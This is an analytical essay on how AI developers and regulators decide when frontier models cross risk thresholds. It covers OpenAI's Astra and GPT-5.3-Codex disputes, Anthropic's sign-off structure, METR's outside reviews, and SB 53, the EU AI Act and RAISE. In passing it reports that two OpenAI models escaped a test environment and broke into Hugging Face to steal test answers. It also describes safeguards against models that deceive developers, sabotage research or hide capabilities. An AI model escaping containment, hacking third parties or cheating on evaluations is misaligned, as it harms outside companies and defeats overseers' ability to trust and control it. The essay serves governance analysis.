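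Further evidence can also confirm a concern, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on August 7, while OpenAI still could not rule out Critical capability, it paused internal activities involving the model until they met stricter security controls. More than three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical capability.

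It is easy to mistake a provisional finding for a settled one. In mid-August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but the company had said only that it might. If the later tests had been reassuring, readers would probably have thought OpenAI was backing down from a finding it had never made.

A serious objection to this rule is that the developer may never be able to meet the burden of proof. Leading models already pass most of the cheap biology tests, so the first stage now flags every new one. The second stage requires evidence that an ability is absent, which is hard to get. Once the safeguards exist, nobody has much reason to pay for a trial that could justify removing them, and the model may be obsolete by the time the results arrive. The case of Opus 4 suggests that a "provisional"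 safeguard could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

How heavy the burden is depends on what the policy asks the developer to show. Suppose a policy allows a developer to remove the safeguards if a trial's 95% confidence interval for absolute uplift lies entirely below 10 percentage points. If 10% of novices succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.10² ≈ 141 people

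in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this. That is less than twice the size of Active Site's trial. If the policy requires the interval to lie below 5 points, the number rises to about 564. It also rises if the model helps a little. With a true uplift of 3 points and the 10-point limit, each group needs about 325 people. A developer can therefore meet some versions of the burden, but the policy has to state the level beforehand, and a very cautious level will amount to a permanent safeguard.

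Other parts of the objection have partial answers. If a trial finds little uplift from a newer, stronger model, developers can also use the result to clear an older, weaker one, so an obsolete result isn't always useless. Policymakers could require the developer to fund a trial within a year, which would give it a reason to find out how much uplift its model provides. A developer can also narrow a safeguard instead of removing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter.

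These answers don't work for CB-2. Nobody has found a practical way to run a large trial there, so the first stage could start a precaution that no feasible evidence would end. That is tolerable if the precaution is a filter with a good access program for biologists, but not if it is an open-ended halt to a model's release. A policy that includes halts should therefore set a date by which someone must decide using the best evidence available, even if it is inconclusive.

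### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Someone also has to interpret a trigger's wording. Almost everyone accepted GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating for cybersecurity, but they disagreed about what the rating required.

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company makes heavy internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing such a model without them. The group argued that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

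OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified its intention in the system card. It based its conclusion that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with the law.

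Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The critics' reading was not new, since an outside commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind.

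OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning from the start. The bigger weakness in its position is that it used two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model had not demonstrated the ability.

The evidence in the system card would have made autonomy hard to rule out. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for autonomy, and wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours. None of this proves that the model could have sabotaged research inside OpenAI, which would also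 require the inclination to do so and a way to avoid detection. But if OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have had to add the safeguards.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its interpretation, since outsiders would otherwise have had much less to criticize. It had also been monitoring internal use for five months, and thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. But it reviewed the model's actions only afterward, and admitted that this was not an adequate safeguard against harm.

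California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. The disagreement returned in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two later models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy in February, because the later models were more advanced.

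Several experts also thought the July models had reached the Critical level. Johnston agreed that a plain reading suggested this, but noted that the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. So the trigger's meaning remained unclear even after a successful attack on a real company. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the two models it had released, as High rather than Critical.

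### Who signs off at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy is unusually explicit about who decides. Staff experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so a company employee would rule first on a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

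Other people can question or constrain the decision, including the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board.

| Who | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Approve risk reports, decide on development and release, propose policy changes | Must share their decisions with the board and the trust |
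| Board | Approves policy changes | Approves a risk report only if comparison with rivals is important to the case |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can demand an outside review, approves the reviewers | Same limit on approving reports |
| At least 200 employees | Read the unredacted report, can report violations anonymously | Cannot block a decision |
| Outside reviewers | Publish their disagreements | Cannot block a decision |

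Few companies have even this much. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

The board and the trust have a say in the decision mainly when Anthropic wants to proceed because its rivals are also taking risks. In that case, both must approve the report. A check makes sense there because a company can almost always argue that others are taking risks too. But if the executives conclude that a model is below a threshold, they can approve the report themselves and inform the board and the trust afterward, even though a mistake would mean missing a threshold. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. This would take little effort, but the executives would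 still judge whether a model had reached that level.

The requirement for outside review has a similar gap. It covers only heavily redacted reports on models past the AI research threshold, so a judgment about CB-1 or CB-2 never triggers it, though the trust can ask for a review. It is also unclear how the rule applies to Anthropic's November 2026 declaration, which was about the company's expected progress, not a particular model. Anthropic could resolve this by treating its next risk report as covered.

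When the rule does apply, it is fairly strong. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and not depend entirely on work from companies like it. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

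### What outside evaluators can see and publish

METR's access to Anthropic has grown in stages. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge what Anthropic was leaving out. It did the same kind of work on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of the sabotage report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a revised March version. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ, so readers can see which criticisms the company had answered.

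In early 2026 METR also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a short statement is useful because readers who can't see the evidence can still learn whether the missing parts matter. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from making the same statement in its November study of the pace of research.

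Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

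Publication delays matter more here than in ordinary research. If an evaluator finds that a model crossed a threshold its developer missed, but publishes a month after the release, the finding can still lead to new safeguards on a hosted model, but it can't prevent the first month of use. Any agreement to delay publication should therefore exempt findings that bear on an imminent release.

These arrangements give outsiders access to evidence but no authority over the decision. Such access can still matter a great deal, since a company that releases a model against METR's published advice would have to explain itself to customers, staff and regulators. It matters less if the evaluator worries that the company will respond to harsh findings by denying it access in future.

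### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make misleading statements about their compliance. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that they must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and that the law protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The risks covered include expert-level help with biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control.

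The developer still writes the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The state can punish it for breaking its own rules, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to avoid precise triggers, since a developer can more easily dispute that it broke a promise to act when risk is "significant" than a promise to act at a score of 60%. Johnston said the law sets a low bar, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

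The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The code asks them to define risk levels by model capabilities. It also asks them to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless they cannot find such evaluators or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This goes further than SB 53, because someone other than the developer reads the framework before anything has gone wrong, and outside testing is the default.

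New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and it leaves developers to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. It differs from SB 53 in giving them 72 hours to report a serious incident.

### Dividing the decision

One way to reduce the conflict of interest is to require independent agreement only for decisions that risk leaving a model with too few safeguards. A developer could add safeguards on its own at any time, for any reason. It would need an independent reviewer's agreement to remove them, to declare a model below a threshold after it had reached the preset marks, or to adopt a reading of its policy that exempted it from a safeguard. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could still have argued in February 2026 that its framework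 required long-range autonomy, but the reviewer would have decided whether that reading was right.

This would also reduce the incentive to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, because a commitment could take effect without executives announcing that their own model was dangerous. They would only have to run the cheap tests honestly, which is easier to check.

Few organizations could do the reviewing. GovAI reports that Anthropic thinks broader outside review isn't feasible yet because there are no well-established organizations for it. GovAI replies that a commitment to work with such organizations would encourage people to create them. Both are probably right, and a developer could start by handing over only decisions to remove safeguards, since these are rare. Reviewers can also be wrong or slow, and they can be too cautious because they get the blame for a missed threshold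 but don't lose revenue from a false alarm. The policy should therefore give them a deadline and require them to publish their reasons, as it would for the developer.

A reviewer that the developer selects and can dismiss is not fully independent, and a developer can always rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic itself recommends in its policy that third parties should ultimately determine which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.
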